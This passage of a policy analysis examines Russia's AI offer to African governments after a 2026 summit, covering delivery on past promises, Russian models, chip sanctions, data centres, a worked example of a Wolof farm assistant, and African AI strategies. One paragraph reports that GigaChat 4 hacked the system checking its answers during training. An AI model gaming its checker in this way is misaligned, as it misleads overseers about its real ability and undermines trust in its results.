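- training for senior and mid-level civil servants, possibly at new centres in Africa

The last two are close to promises in the AI declaration, in which the governments again support market access and courses for officials. In these areas the declaration mainly extends older promises to a new technology. An existing training programme can add a course on AI more cheaply than Russia could build a new programme, but relying on it raises the question of how many officials it has trained, and the plan sets no target to compare that number with.

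The old plan does badly against Ndayishimiye's criteria. It has no budget, and its only timetable, apart from a few annual events, is the period it covers. It assigns the work to "relevant ministries, institutions, organizations and structures", so nobody in particular is responsible for telemedicine or tax software. It has no indicators, although the governments promised regular reviews. They also planned separate roadmaps and projects with particular countries, which may well have their own dates and budgets.

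A few points are concrete enough for an outsider to check, including the 2023 promise to "establish a Russia-Africa Dialogue on Information Security". Three years later, in the Moscow Declaration, the governments proposed a permanent high-level dialogue covering information security, among other subjects. Officials may have started a more modest dialogue in the meantime, and the leaders may now want to upgrade it. But if the dialogue promised in 2023 had been working well, it's a little odd that the governments didn't present the new one as a continuation, at least in Xinhua's summary. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because information security was the digital subject Russia cared about most and a dialogue costs very little.

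### What Russia has delivered

Halfway through the old plan, the foreign ministers' conference at Sirius University in Sochi covered digital and technological cooperation. HSE University's *Center for African Studies participated in the First Ministerial Conference* reports a session on building skills in e-governance. The ministers also adopted a statement on information security, which again gave that subject more prominence than AI. Officials may have learned something from the session, but it was far less than the delivery of a working tax system.

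Some cooperation on AI has gone ahead outside the action plan. A June 2025 list of foreign signatories on a website of the Russian industry group Alliance for AI includes Kampala International University, Cavendish University Uganda and companies from several African countries. They appear to have signed the alliance's code of AI ethics. Universities and companies can sign such a code without waiting for their governments, but signing is free and doesn't show that anyone has built or bought a system.

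Trade has the clearest target and result. Putin pledged in 2019 to raise annual trade with Africa to $40 billion within five years. In 2025, a year after the deadline, it was about $27 billion, a third below the target, according to the Institute for Security Studies. He now aims for more than $50 billion. China's trade with Africa was $348 billion in 2025, about 13 times Russia's. Russia's trade with the continent is concentrated in a few countries, particularly in North Africa, and much of it consists of Russian exports such as grain, fuel, metals and fertiliser.

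Independent analysts see this as part of a wider pattern. In *Russia–Africa Summit*, Tighisti Amare (2026) of Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that Moscow is engaging more with Africa but that its delivery is limited. Amare says its engagement outside security remains uneven and that the summit alone is unlikely to change that. Brawley Benson (2026), in *At the Third Russia-Africa Summit, Moscow Talked Big. But Who Was Listening?*, a news analysis for The Moscow Times, found few surprises in the event and asked whether cooperation with Russia was still worth it for African countries nearly five years into the full-scale war in Ukraine. Analysts told him that the answer depends on whom one asks. Benson writes that the summit itself benefits both sides, because Russia shows that it has friends outside the West and African leaders gain prestige and a chance at trade deals. On that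 view, a declaration can be useful to those who adopt it even if nobody carries it out.

The Institute for Security Studies attributes the shortfall partly to money. Russia's draft budget for 2027 allocates roughly $203 billion, or 35 per cent of federal spending, to defence, which leaves less for large projects in Africa. Big commitments also take years. Egypt's El Dabaa nuclear plant shows that Russia can take on large projects, but other countries that sign nuclear agreements may wait a long time for construction to begin. After the Moscow summit, Ghana's government announced Russian support for a proposed nuclear plant of 2,000 megawatts. In early November, the institute treated this as another ambitious commitment that depends on whether Russia follows through.

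Russian officials don't really deny that results have lagged. In August, Maria Zakharova said that the potential for trade and investment "has not yet been fully realized, as everyone admits", according to Interfax's *Substantial set of intergovt documents, deals planned to be signed* (2026). She gave this as a reason for the summit to focus on economics and listed digitalisation, "including the adoption of artificial intelligence", among the priorities. Putin said that $27 billion a year was "only the beginning", Vesti reported. He could also point to attendance, which the Institute for Security Studies puts at 21 heads of state in Moscow, up from 17 leaders in 2023, although there were 43 in 2019.

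Optimism about the future is a weak reply to a missed target, but the critics' best figure, $27 billion in trade, doesn't measure work on technology. The value of trade rises and falls with the price of grain and fuel, and it can't show whether Russian teachers ran a good course for Ugandan officials. Better evidence would be the number of people trained, or the number of digital systems still in use after two years. Neither Putin nor Zakharova offered such figures in the remarks quoted here.

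Russia will probably do better on its training promises than the trade record suggests, but the record is probably a fairly good guide to anything that needs a lot of money. The Institute for Security Studies argues that Russia has concentrated on areas where modest spending brings a large political return, such as military training and arms supplies. Short AI courses for civil servants would fit that approach well because they are cheap, and Russia could start them within months. Data centres would be harder to fund because Russia's army needs the same scarce capital.

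## What AI can Russia supply to African countries?

Russia can supply AI models, some of which anyone can download for free, and train people to use them. It has few chips to offer because it struggles to get enough for itself.

Putin told the summit that Russia had what AI needs, referring to mathematicians and energy. The broader claim that Russia has "all the necessary components" appears in the headline and opening line of RIA Novosti's report, but not in its quotations from him. That evening, however, Putin told journalists that Russia, along with the United States and China, was one of the few countries acquiring "full sovereignty in digital technologies", RIA Novosti reported. For that, a country would also need its own chips and data centres, and the money to pay for them.

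Kenya's foreign minister, Musalia Mudavadi, said on 28 October that Russia's achievements in AI put it among the strongest countries in the field, according to RIA Novosti. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else. Both assessments could be right, since a country can rank near the top and still be far behind the first two.

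### Models

Russia's two best-known AI developers are Sber and Yandex. Sber, the brand of the state-controlled Sberbank, makes GigaChat. Yandex, the country's main search company, makes Alice AI. Both companies publish open-weight models.

Sber launched GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026, four weeks after the summit. It also released a smaller version, GigaChat 4 37B, and the Kandinsky 6.5 image and video models at the same time, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). The large GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It is available under the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, even in commercial products, as Alexander Antipov explains in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (SecurityLab, 2026).

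GigaChat 4 uses only about 41 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Many of its layers contain 256 specialised blocks, called experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active. This greatly reduces the computation needed, but all the experts must still be held in memory because the next token may need different ones.

GigaChat 4 is much better at programming than its predecessor, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. According to Antipov, it scored 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects, up from 64.7 per cent. The American company Anthropic reported the same score for its Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so Sber is about a year behind on this test.

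Other results are more mixed. The table combines scores from Antipov with scores from a Sber press release, which Pskov Information Agency published as *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026).

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks done through a command line) | 71.3% | Mistral 4 Large 77.8%, GLM-5.3 71.7%, DeepSeek 4.1 61.8% |
| HLE (very hard academic questions) | 23.9% | DeepSeek 4.1 43.4% |
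| General tasks, such as following instructions | 87 points | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 87, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.5 82 |
| Conversation in Russian | 86 points | Qwen 3.5 82, GLM-5.3 73 |

Sber compared GigaChat 4 only with open models from France's Mistral and Chinese developers, which leaves out the strongest American models. GigaChat 4's clearest win is in Russian conversation, which is of little use to a ministry that works in French or Swahili. The large gap on HLE matters for anyone who wants help with medicine or engineering.

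In early June 2026 the 13 highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were all American or Chinese, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). The American model Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61.4 points, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro came thirteenth with 51.5. Sber compared GigaChat 4 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, among other models, and put both in the same leading group. If the two are about equal, GigaChat 4 would have ranked around thirteenth in June, roughly 10 points behind Claude Opus 4.8. GigaChat 4 was released more than five months after that ranking.

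Russian industry leaders put the country's overall AI lag at about six months in September 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* puts it at three to five years. For models, the lag is probably a year or somewhat more. Sber's progress has been uneven. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, the flagship it submitted in March 2026, ranked only 22nd on a Russian-language benchmark, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026).

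Yandex's most interesting release for foreign developers is Alice AI Foundation LLM, from September 2026. It has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, Alexandra Monakhova reports in *Яндекс открыл доступ к новой ИИ-модели Alice AI Foundation LLM*. According to *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*, by the pseudonymous iXBT.com writer Darth Sahara (2026), it beats models from DeepSeek and Nvidia's Nemotron family on code and olympiad mathematics with half as many active parameters.

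However, the Yandex model is only pretrained, so it can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. A developer would have to train it further before a civil servant could use it. Yandex treats it as an experiment on the way to a reasoning model, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, according to Open Systems' *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026). Ten days earlier, Yandex had released another pretrained model, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain* (2026).

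Yandex stresses that it trained its models from scratch, probably because not every Russian developer does. Some leading Russian models build on Chinese ones, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished as To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*. Sber's GigaChat 4 handles long documents with a technique from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the page for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* refers users to DeepSeek's guide for setting up a model of that size. Developers everywhere reuse published methods, but doing so fits poorly with "full sovereignty".

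According to Pskov Information Agency, Sber counts it among GigaChat 4's achievements that, during training, the model hacked the system checking its answers so that the checker began solving the mathematics problems for it. The new version's main selling point is that it can work unsupervised for hours. This incident gives any ministry planning to use it that way a good reason to test it first.

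### Chips

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The best ones come from the American company Nvidia, whose main manufacturer is in Taiwan. Since February 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales of advanced chips to Russia, and it normally refuses one. The rule also covers chips made in foreign factories with American technology, so the Taiwanese manufacturer needs a licence too. Russian companies can still buy through middlemen in other countries, but they pay more and cannot count on repairs.

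Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the 2022 invasion, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The analysis leaves out some shipments through third countries, so the real fall was probably smaller. To Vima reports that the newspaper also found that the share of Russia's graphics processors and other advanced parts coming from China and Hong Kong rose from 22 per cent in 2021 to 92 per cent in 2024.

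If the two figures cover roughly the same goods, Chinese supply did not replace what Russia lost. For every 100 units Russia imported in 2021, it imported only 16 in 2024, and the number from China and Hong Kong fell from 22 to about 15. China's share rose mainly because almost everyone else stopped selling. Some of the 15 may have been Western chips that passed through Hong Kong.

In May 2026 Sberbank said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat, according to the Atlantic Council. Allen Maggard, an analyst at the security research group C4ADS, argues in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* that Russia's defence industry can still afford Western chips for particular weapons, but its civilian technology sector cannot. This matters for Africa because the declaration covers only civilian AI. China may not have many chips to spare. In November Epoch AI published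 a report on China's "compute gap" with its rivals.

Russia cannot fill the gap from its own factories. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russia's industrial plan sets 2030 as the target for mastering 28-nanometre production, a technology from 2011, while the leading AI chips use 3-nanometre production. Smaller numbers mean newer methods that fit more circuits onto a chip. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers presented what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. The platform's data sheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which the United States bans from export to Russia.

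In October 2026, two weeks before the summit, a Russian government working group proposed allowing foreign GPUs in state systems and critical infrastructure because there were no Russian ones, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре* (2026). A month later, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia*, a comparison of Chinese replacements for Nvidia chips, described Russian companies as suffering a "real microchip famine".

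The government of Kenya or Senegal would probably find it easier than Sber to buy an Nvidia server legally, if it had the money. Russian suppliers could deliver servers with Chinese chips, but the buyer could also order those from China.

### Data centres and electricity

Russia could sell African customers online access to computing capacity in Russia, but the main problem would be finding spare machines. Distance would be only a small problem, because a text answer is no worse for arriving a fraction of a second late.

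Russia's national AI strategy, in the version Putin approved in February 2024, put the country's total supercomputing capacity at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 and set a target of at least 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. To meet the target, Russia would have to increase its capacity nearly fourteenfold in eight years while under a chip embargo.

Demand within Russia is growing even faster. Use of GPU cloud services there rose by 507 per cent, or about sixfold, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Спрос на GPU-инфраструктуру в России за год взлетел в шесть раз* (2026), which cites research by the cloud provider Reg.Oblako. One provider's estimate of use does not measure the country's capacity, but it suggests that African customers would have to compete with Russian ones for the same machines.

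Putin's claim about energy is better supported. Siberia has surplus electricity and a cold climate, which lowers the cost of cooling. Companies are building data centres there, mainly for Chinese customers, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub*. Russia requires companies to store Russian users' personal data on Russian territory, so a Chinese firm with many Russian users needs machines in the country. African ministries have no such legal reason to use Russian data centres, and some will have data laws that favour storing data in their own countries.

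Even Russia's energy advantage will cost money to maintain. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, has estimated that the country needs 40 trillion roubles for power generation and 5 trillion for grids over 16 years, according to AllMind AI, a news aggregator that is not very reliable. That averages about 2.8 trillion roubles a year. Vedyakhin also warned against spending too much on AI infrastructure while the returns are uncertain.

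Surplus power in Siberia also can't run servers in Africa. If an African government wants to host AI on its own territory, it needs reliable electricity there, and Russia would take many years to build a power station.

### Researchers and money

Russia has a strong mathematical tradition, and GigaChat 4 is evidence that it still has people who can train a very large model. But emigration and cuts to civilian research since the invasion have weakened its research base, according to the Atlantic Council.

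The most successful Russian high-tech businesses now operate abroad, according to a July analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Its main example is Nebius, a Netherlands-based company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh. Nebius signed a multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with computing power. Carnegie considers such a deal impossible for a company in Russia, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to have access to its clients' data. In Russia, the social media company VK has lost more than 80 per cent of its market value in five years despite state support.

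bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* takes the argument further and calls the domestic AI sector a "niche, state-oriented backwater". That was a fair description of its finances, but it is too harsh on the models. Few countries have a company that can publish a competitive model with 708 billion parameters. Russia has one mainly because a very large state-controlled bank pays for it, and the bank's generosity could end if its priorities change. An African ministry would keep any model it had already downloaded, but it might wait in vain for the next one.

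### What is on offer

Russian officials made several offers at the summit, none very specific. On the first day Putin proposed transferring Russian technology to African countries, according to Vedomosti's *Что сказал Владимир Путин на форуме «Россия-Африка»* (2026). The same day, according to RIA Novosti, a foreign ministry official named Akulchev said Russia was ready to share its potential in AI, meaning its specialists, science and energy, without political conditions. The phrase "without political conditions" is aimed at Western donors, who sometimes link money to human rights or elections, and doesn't mean that Russia would provide these things free of charge.

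Digital government is the field where Putin claimed results. According to RIA Novosti, he said projects involving Russian businesses were already under way, but he named no project, country or stage of completion, so the claim cannot be checked.

The projects that outsiders can identify are digital in a broad sense and have little to do with government AI:

- Angola's communications satellite, Angosat-2, is complete. Angola ordered its first satellite from Russia in 2009. It launched in 2017 and failed within months, and Russia put a replacement into orbit in October 2022.
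- Yango, a ride-hailing service that grew out of Yandex, is in commercial operation in several African countries, including Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Senegal. It uses software to match drivers and passengers, but it is a private business and owes nothing to the declaration.

A working Russian AI system in an African tax office or hospital would be much better evidence, and Russian officials would have had good reason to present one in Moscow.

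Education is a more credible offer because Russia already teaches many African students. Putin said at the 2023 summit that about 35,000 Africans were studying in Russia and that the state would fund more than 4,700 places for African students in the following academic year. Those figures cover all subjects, so no one can judge this part of the offer until Russia says how many places are in AI.

Maxim Kolesnikov, Russia's first deputy minister of economic development, told a session on AI, science and human resources that Russia had supported 13 AI research centres since 2021, and he invited African scientists to work with them, according to Sputnik Arabic's *روسيا تدعم 13 مركزا بحثيا في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Most of the centres are parts of universities and institutes, and the first group included HSE University, ITMO University and Skoltech.

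Joint work with such a centre could be valuable. A linguist from Dakar could bring recordings of Wolof, the main language of Senegal, and a Russian team could bring experience in training models for small languages, since GigaChat's training texts include languages of Russia's minorities. They would have to agree beforehand who owns the recordings and who may publish the model. They would also need computing time, which Russian researchers are short of.

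### Worked example: an assistant in Wolof

If Senegal's agriculture ministry wanted an assistant to answer farmers' questions about seeds, pests and prices in Wolof, it could pay for a GigaChat service hosted in Russia, run an open-weight Russian model on its own servers, or train such a model further on Wolof data. Antipov's list of GigaChat 4's training languages includes English, French and Arabic, which are widely used in Africa, but not Wolof. The ministry should therefore expect from the start that answers will be decent in French but poor in Wolof.

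#### A service hosted in Russia

This is the quickest choice, and the pilot could be running in weeks. The ministry's programmers connect their app to the service over the internet, pay for what they use and need no special hardware.

But each question goes to a Russian data centre. A farmer who asks about a loan may include a name, a phone number and the size of a debt, and the provider would hold all of it under Russian law. The provider also decides when to update the model. If a new version is better at Russian but worse at Wolof, the ministry may be unable to keep the old one. The provider or the Russian authorities can switch the service off, and problems with international payments could also stop it.

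#### An open-weight model on the ministry's servers

Before it buys any machines, the ministry needs to know how much memory the model takes up. The rule is simple:

memory for the weights ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The weights are the trained parameters. If each is stored in one byte, a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 10 gigabytes (GB), and one with 700 billion about 700 GB. Using two bytes per parameter is more precise but doubles these figures. Developers can also store each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

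| Model | Parameters | Memory at one byte each | Likely hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3.1 Lightning | 10 billion | 10 GB | one ordinary graphics card |
| GigaChat 4 37B | 37 billion | 37 GB | one 80 GB data-centre chip |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 432 billion | 432 GB | one server with eight 80 GB chips |
| GigaChat 4 | 708 billion | 708 GB | two servers with eight 80 GB chips each |

A server with eight 80 GB Nvidia H100 chips has 640 GB of memory, which is too little for GigaChat 4. Antipov reports that Sber therefore recommends two servers, with 1,280 GB in total. The model leaves 572 GB of this free for the conversations the servers are processing, which take up a lot of space when many users submit long documents. The previous model, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, fits on one server with about 200 GB to spare, so the ministry could halve its hardware bill by using it instead.

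Two such servers can draw about 20 kilowatts, not counting cooling, so the ministry also needs steady power and a backup generator. In Russia, deploying a leading language model cost 38.8 million roubles on average in summer 2026, up from 13.7 million in 2025, according to estimates by the provider MWS Cloud in CNews' *В России зафиксирован почти трехкратный рост стоимости внедрения ИИ* (2026). Prices in Dakar would differ, but if they follow the same trend, waiting would make deployment more expensive.

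The small model, GigaChat 3.1 Lightning, is far cheaper. The developer's page, ai-sage's *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B-GGUF*, has instructions for running a compressed version on a personal computer. The model would probably answer simple questions in French, but it would make more mistakes than the large models, and a wrong answer about pesticide doses could hurt someone. GigaChat 4 37B is a sensible technical compromise, but its special licence is stricter than the large model's, so the ministry's lawyers should read it first.

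By using its own servers, the ministry keeps farmers' questions in Senegal. Sber's head of technology, Andrey Belevtsev, said of an earlier release that companies that install the weights in closed systems "retain complete control over their confidential information", according to a statement carried by Mid-East.Info. He was speaking of Russian companies, but the MIT licence has the same terms in Senegal. *GigaChat Family* (2025) states that the licence permits rehosting, further training and commercial use without restrictions.

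The ministry also decides when to update the model and when to shut it down. Sber cannot turn off a model on a disconnected server in Dakar. But the ministry has to do the work that a provider would otherwise do, such as fixing security holes and replacing broken chips, and it needs engineers who won't leave for better-paid jobs at a bank.

The ministry can do all of this without the AI declaration. It can download GigaChat 4 without Russia's permission, just as it can download a Chinese or French model and run it on the same machines.

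#### An open-weight model trained further on Wolof

The model would probably need more training to answer well in Wolof. The ministry would collect, say, 20,000 farmers' questions with answers from agronomists, and engineers would use them to adjust the model. They would then test it on another 500 questions not used in training. Many farmers would rather speak than type, so the ministry would also need recordings and a separate speech recognition model.

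Training a model takes more memory than running it. With common methods, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine also stores corrections to the parameters and a record of earlier corrections. The 10-billion-parameter model would therefore need 160 GB, and GigaChat 4 would need more than 11,000 GB, which most ministries would be unable to provide.

Engineers can avoid most of this by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on. For the 10-billion-parameter model, the frozen parameters take 20 GB at two bytes each, and an add-on with 100 million parameters takes another 1.6 GB at 16 bytes each. The total of about 22 GB, plus working memory, fits easily on a single data-centre chip. The add-on can teach the model a style and many facts about farming, but it may not be enough if the original model was trained on very little Wolof. Engineers would then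 need far more text and a longer round of training. Sber has published a base version of GigaChat 4 that is suitable for this, and Yandex's unfinished model could also be used.

| | Hosted in Russia | On the ministry's servers | Trained further on Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | the Russian provider | the ministry | the ministry, and anyone it hires for the training |
| Who controls updates? | the provider | the ministry, if Sber publishes new versions | the ministry, which must repeat the training for each new version |
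| Who can shut it down? | the provider or the Russian authorities | the ministry | the ministry |

The ministry could easily lose this control through the contract. If a Russian company trains the model in its own data centre, the recordings leave Senegal, and the company may keep both the recordings and the improved model. The ministry should insist on receiving the finished weights and the training data, and on the right to hire someone else for the next round of training.

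A cautious ministry could start with a mid-sized Russian model on one server, let agricultural advisers use it in French, and save their questions with the farmers' consent. After a year it would have real questions to use for training in Wolof, and its staff would know whether the model was worth keeping. Russia could probably help most by sending a few experienced engineers to Dakar for that year, which would require no scarce chips and cost less than a server.

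## What do African governments want from AI partners, and who else is offering it?

African governments want computing capacity, trained people, better data, models that work in African languages, and money. They set out most of these aims in a joint strategy in 2024 and a joint declaration in 2025. Russia could help with training and models, but it has rivals with more chips and capital, including China, the Gulf states and American cloud companies.

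Until a few years ago, African AI policy was mostly about ethics, digital literacy and help for start-ups, according to Ndege's (2026) TechCabal article *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*. Governments now discuss cloud services, sovereign data, regional computing capacity and local-language models. AI was a main subject when African leaders met in Nairobi on 12 May 2026 for the Africa Forward Summit, which Kenya co-hosted with France.

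### The two African texts

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is older and longer than the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The union's Executive Council, which consists of ministers, adopted the strategy in Accra in July 2024. Ministers and officials signed the declaration in Kigali, the Rwandan capital, on 4 April 2025. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains its wording and signatories.

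| Aim | Strategy, 2024 | Kigali declaration, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | investment in powerful computers, cloud services and green data centres | sovereign machines serving every region, with affordable access for universities and start-ups |
| Skills | AI teaching for everyone from schoolchildren to members of parliament | new curricula, stronger PhD programmes and an African scientific panel |
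| Data | regional pools of data and easier sharing of non-personal data | a framework for open African datasets and open models |
| Local languages | research on how to preserve them | no separate commitment |
| Funding | mainly African public and private money | a $60 billion Africa AI Fund |

The AI declaration adopted in Moscow best fits the row on skills, because training is the only subject on which the governments promised to act. For computing capacity, it includes only a principle of equal access.

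### What has become of the strategy

In its strategy, the African Union gives foreign partners a supporting role. It asks them to help build datasets, computing capacity, skills and research, but argues that AI in Africa should "primarily rely on" African investment if the continent is to have sovereign capabilities. It also admits that African companies invest very little in AI. If that doesn't change, governments will have to fund AI themselves or accept more foreign control than they would like.

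The union is also unhappy about who holds African data. According to the strategy, a handful of companies have most of the data on Africa's population, while local developers can't access most of the data their own governments and businesses collect. A start-up in Lagos may therefore know less about Nigerian shoppers than a foreign social media company. A partner could help by paying to digitise and clean public records, provided the results stay open to African developers.

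The first phase of the union's plan, in 2025 and 2026, is for preparation, such as writing national strategies and finding money. The union plans a review in 2027 and will start the core projects only in 2028, so a supplier that offers a data centre today is ahead of the plan.

The clearest progress is in national strategies. Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Libya and Nigeria all adopted one in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study based on a workshop with officials from 12 countries. Most African countries still had none in April 2026. In an April 2025 statement carried by Future Media News (2025), the union said it was helping its members include AI in their development plans and keep their experts at home, under a five-year implementation plan. These steps are useful preparation, but they don't give African researchers faster computers.

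### What has become of the Kigali declaration

Of the 54 African members of the UN, all but Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are listed as signatories. Many of the governments represented in Moscow had therefore supported a detailed African programme 18 months earlier.

The two declarations are not fully consistent. In Kigali the governments promised an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, while in Moscow they supported non-discriminatory standards and fair access to markets. If Ghana's tax authority gave African bidders a 10 per cent price advantage in a tender for a chatbot, a Kenyan company could cite the Kigali declaration to defend the rule, and a Russian company could cite the Moscow declaration to oppose it. The Russian argument would be weaker, because a price preference isn't a technical standard. But African officials should probably decide which principle takes priority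 before a supplier raises the question.

The $60 billion Africa AI Fund is the most ambitious promise in the declaration. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* reported that the fund still existed largely on paper nine months after the summit. No one had explained how much each government, development bank or investor would pay, or by when. A Moroccan official was encouraged that the fund at least had a dollar figure. Government debt is one reason for doubt. It averaged 66 per cent of GDP across Africa in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Split equally among the signatories, $60 billion would come to about $1.15 billion each, which Nigeria might raise over several years but the Gambia could not.

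The governments also endorsed an Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of African states working on digital policy, formally established the council, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), although News Ghana described its structure as still unclear in January 2026. Paul Kagame chairs Smart Africa's board, which includes 42 heads of state.

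The council held its first in-person meeting in March 2026 on the sidelines of a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Smart Africa's director for AI spoke afterwards of progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships (Wolfenden, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, 2026). Wolfenden mentions no specific projects, funding amounts or dates. On 1 December, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched another body, the AI Leaders Collective, which is supposed to turn African priorities into results (Africapreneurs, *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective*, 2026).

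Other fundraising schemes have also appeared. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. In October a UNDP delegation spent three days at the bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP 2026). Akinwumi Adesina, the bank's former president, then proposed a $10 billion technology fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead 2026, in iAfrica). A new proposal of that size, a year and a half after Kigali, suggests that Adesina doesn't expect the first fund to be enough.

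### How much computing capacity Africa has

Africa has about a fifth of the world's people and 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to an industry report summarised by Mzekandaba (2026) in *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push*. The industry measures capacity by the electricity a data centre's computers can draw. Africa has 360 megawatts (MW) in operation, 238 MW under construction and 656 MW planned. According to the report, Africa's share will probably stay about the same even if companies build all of this, because other regions are building so fast.

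Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics gives a higher figure of roughly 500 to 600 MW, according to *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026). The two counts may differ because they include different buildings. By either figure, Africa has around 1 per cent or less of the total.

For AI the position is worse, because many data centres hold ordinary servers that store files and run websites. Zibi puts Africa's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 0.2 per cent, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*. The gap per person follows from two shares:

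AI capacity per person, relative to the world average ≈ 0.2% ÷ 20% = 0.01

Africa has about a hundredth of the world's average computing power per person. Only 5 per cent of African AI innovators have as much as they need, according to UNDP's *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution*.

Operators of some African data centres report unused racks and disappointing returns, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), which blames uncertain demand and the cost of graphics processors. Manufacturers favour the giant cloud companies, so small African buyers pay high prices and wait a long time for delivery. A new data centre would not help a start-up in Kampala that can't afford the chips to put in it. A partner that pooled orders from 50 such companies, or rented out chips by the hour, might help more.

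Governments can also create demand for local servers. Zibi argues that when they move work such as national identity systems onto these servers, investment follows. That is plausible, because a ministry with a ten-year contract is a safer customer than a start-up. But if a government moves its records before the servers are reliable, its citizens will suffer when they fail.

### Electricity

Power is now the main limit on new data centres, particularly in South Africa, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Outages are common in most African countries, and the African Union notes in the strategy that networks and data centres often use generators as their main source of power. About 600 million Africans have no reliable electricity, according to News Ghana.

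In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 MW and could grow to 1,000 MW. The first stage would equal more than a quarter of the 360 MW of data-centre capacity now active in Africa. The full version would need almost half as much power as Kenya's peak demand in 2025, which was a little over 2,000 MW. To supply it, Kenya would have to build many new power stations or take electricity away from homes and factories.

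Solar panels with batteries are much quicker to install than the nuclear plants Russia offers, and developers already combine renewable power with storage, according to Baker McKenzie.

### Skills and languages

Africans made up about 4 per cent of the world's AI workforce in 2025, according to allAfrica, a much larger share than Africa's 0.2 per cent of AI computing capacity. This suggests that many African specialists work abroad or on rented foreign machines. The officials at the OECD workshop also complained about losing trained people to other countries. Well-paid research posts in Nairobi would reduce this loss, which scholarships in Moscow or Paris can worsen.

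Money is concentrated too. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received more than 83 per cent of the funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025, according to News Ghana. Talented programmers in Malawi or Chad have good reasons to move, even within Africa.

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, according to a speaker in *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), a session transcript from the IGF, a UN forum on internet policy. The speaker worried that if outsiders train models on these languages, the models will carry outsiders' biases. Masakhane, a network of African researchers founded in 2018, has made open tests covering more than 100 of the languages, according to the OECD. That is about one in twenty, but it probably includes most of the languages with tens of millions of speakers.

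The OECD's findings on farming suggest different priorities for AI partnerships from those presidents tend to discuss. Agriculture employs roughly 45 to 60 per cent of African workers. To be useful to them, an AI adviser needs soil maps, weather data and local prices, but it doesn't need to run on one of the world's best models. Farmers also have to hear its advice from someone they trust, such as a government agricultural adviser or a cooperative. Smallholders can rarely pay for it, so the state or a donor must. A foreign partner could do a lot of good here for the price of a few chips, although a soil survey attracts less publicity than a data centre.

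### Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa

Egypt wants its own language model and has developed Karnak, an open-weight Arabic model that already handles official documents and supports public services. Egypt can pursue this because it has a large state and shares a written language with many other countries, which makes training text easier to find. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2020, earlier than most African countries, and updated it in 2025. It also plans to expand its AI workforce to 30,000 professionals and earn $42.7 billion a year from AI, according to News Ghana. It mainly needs partners for chips and specialist help.

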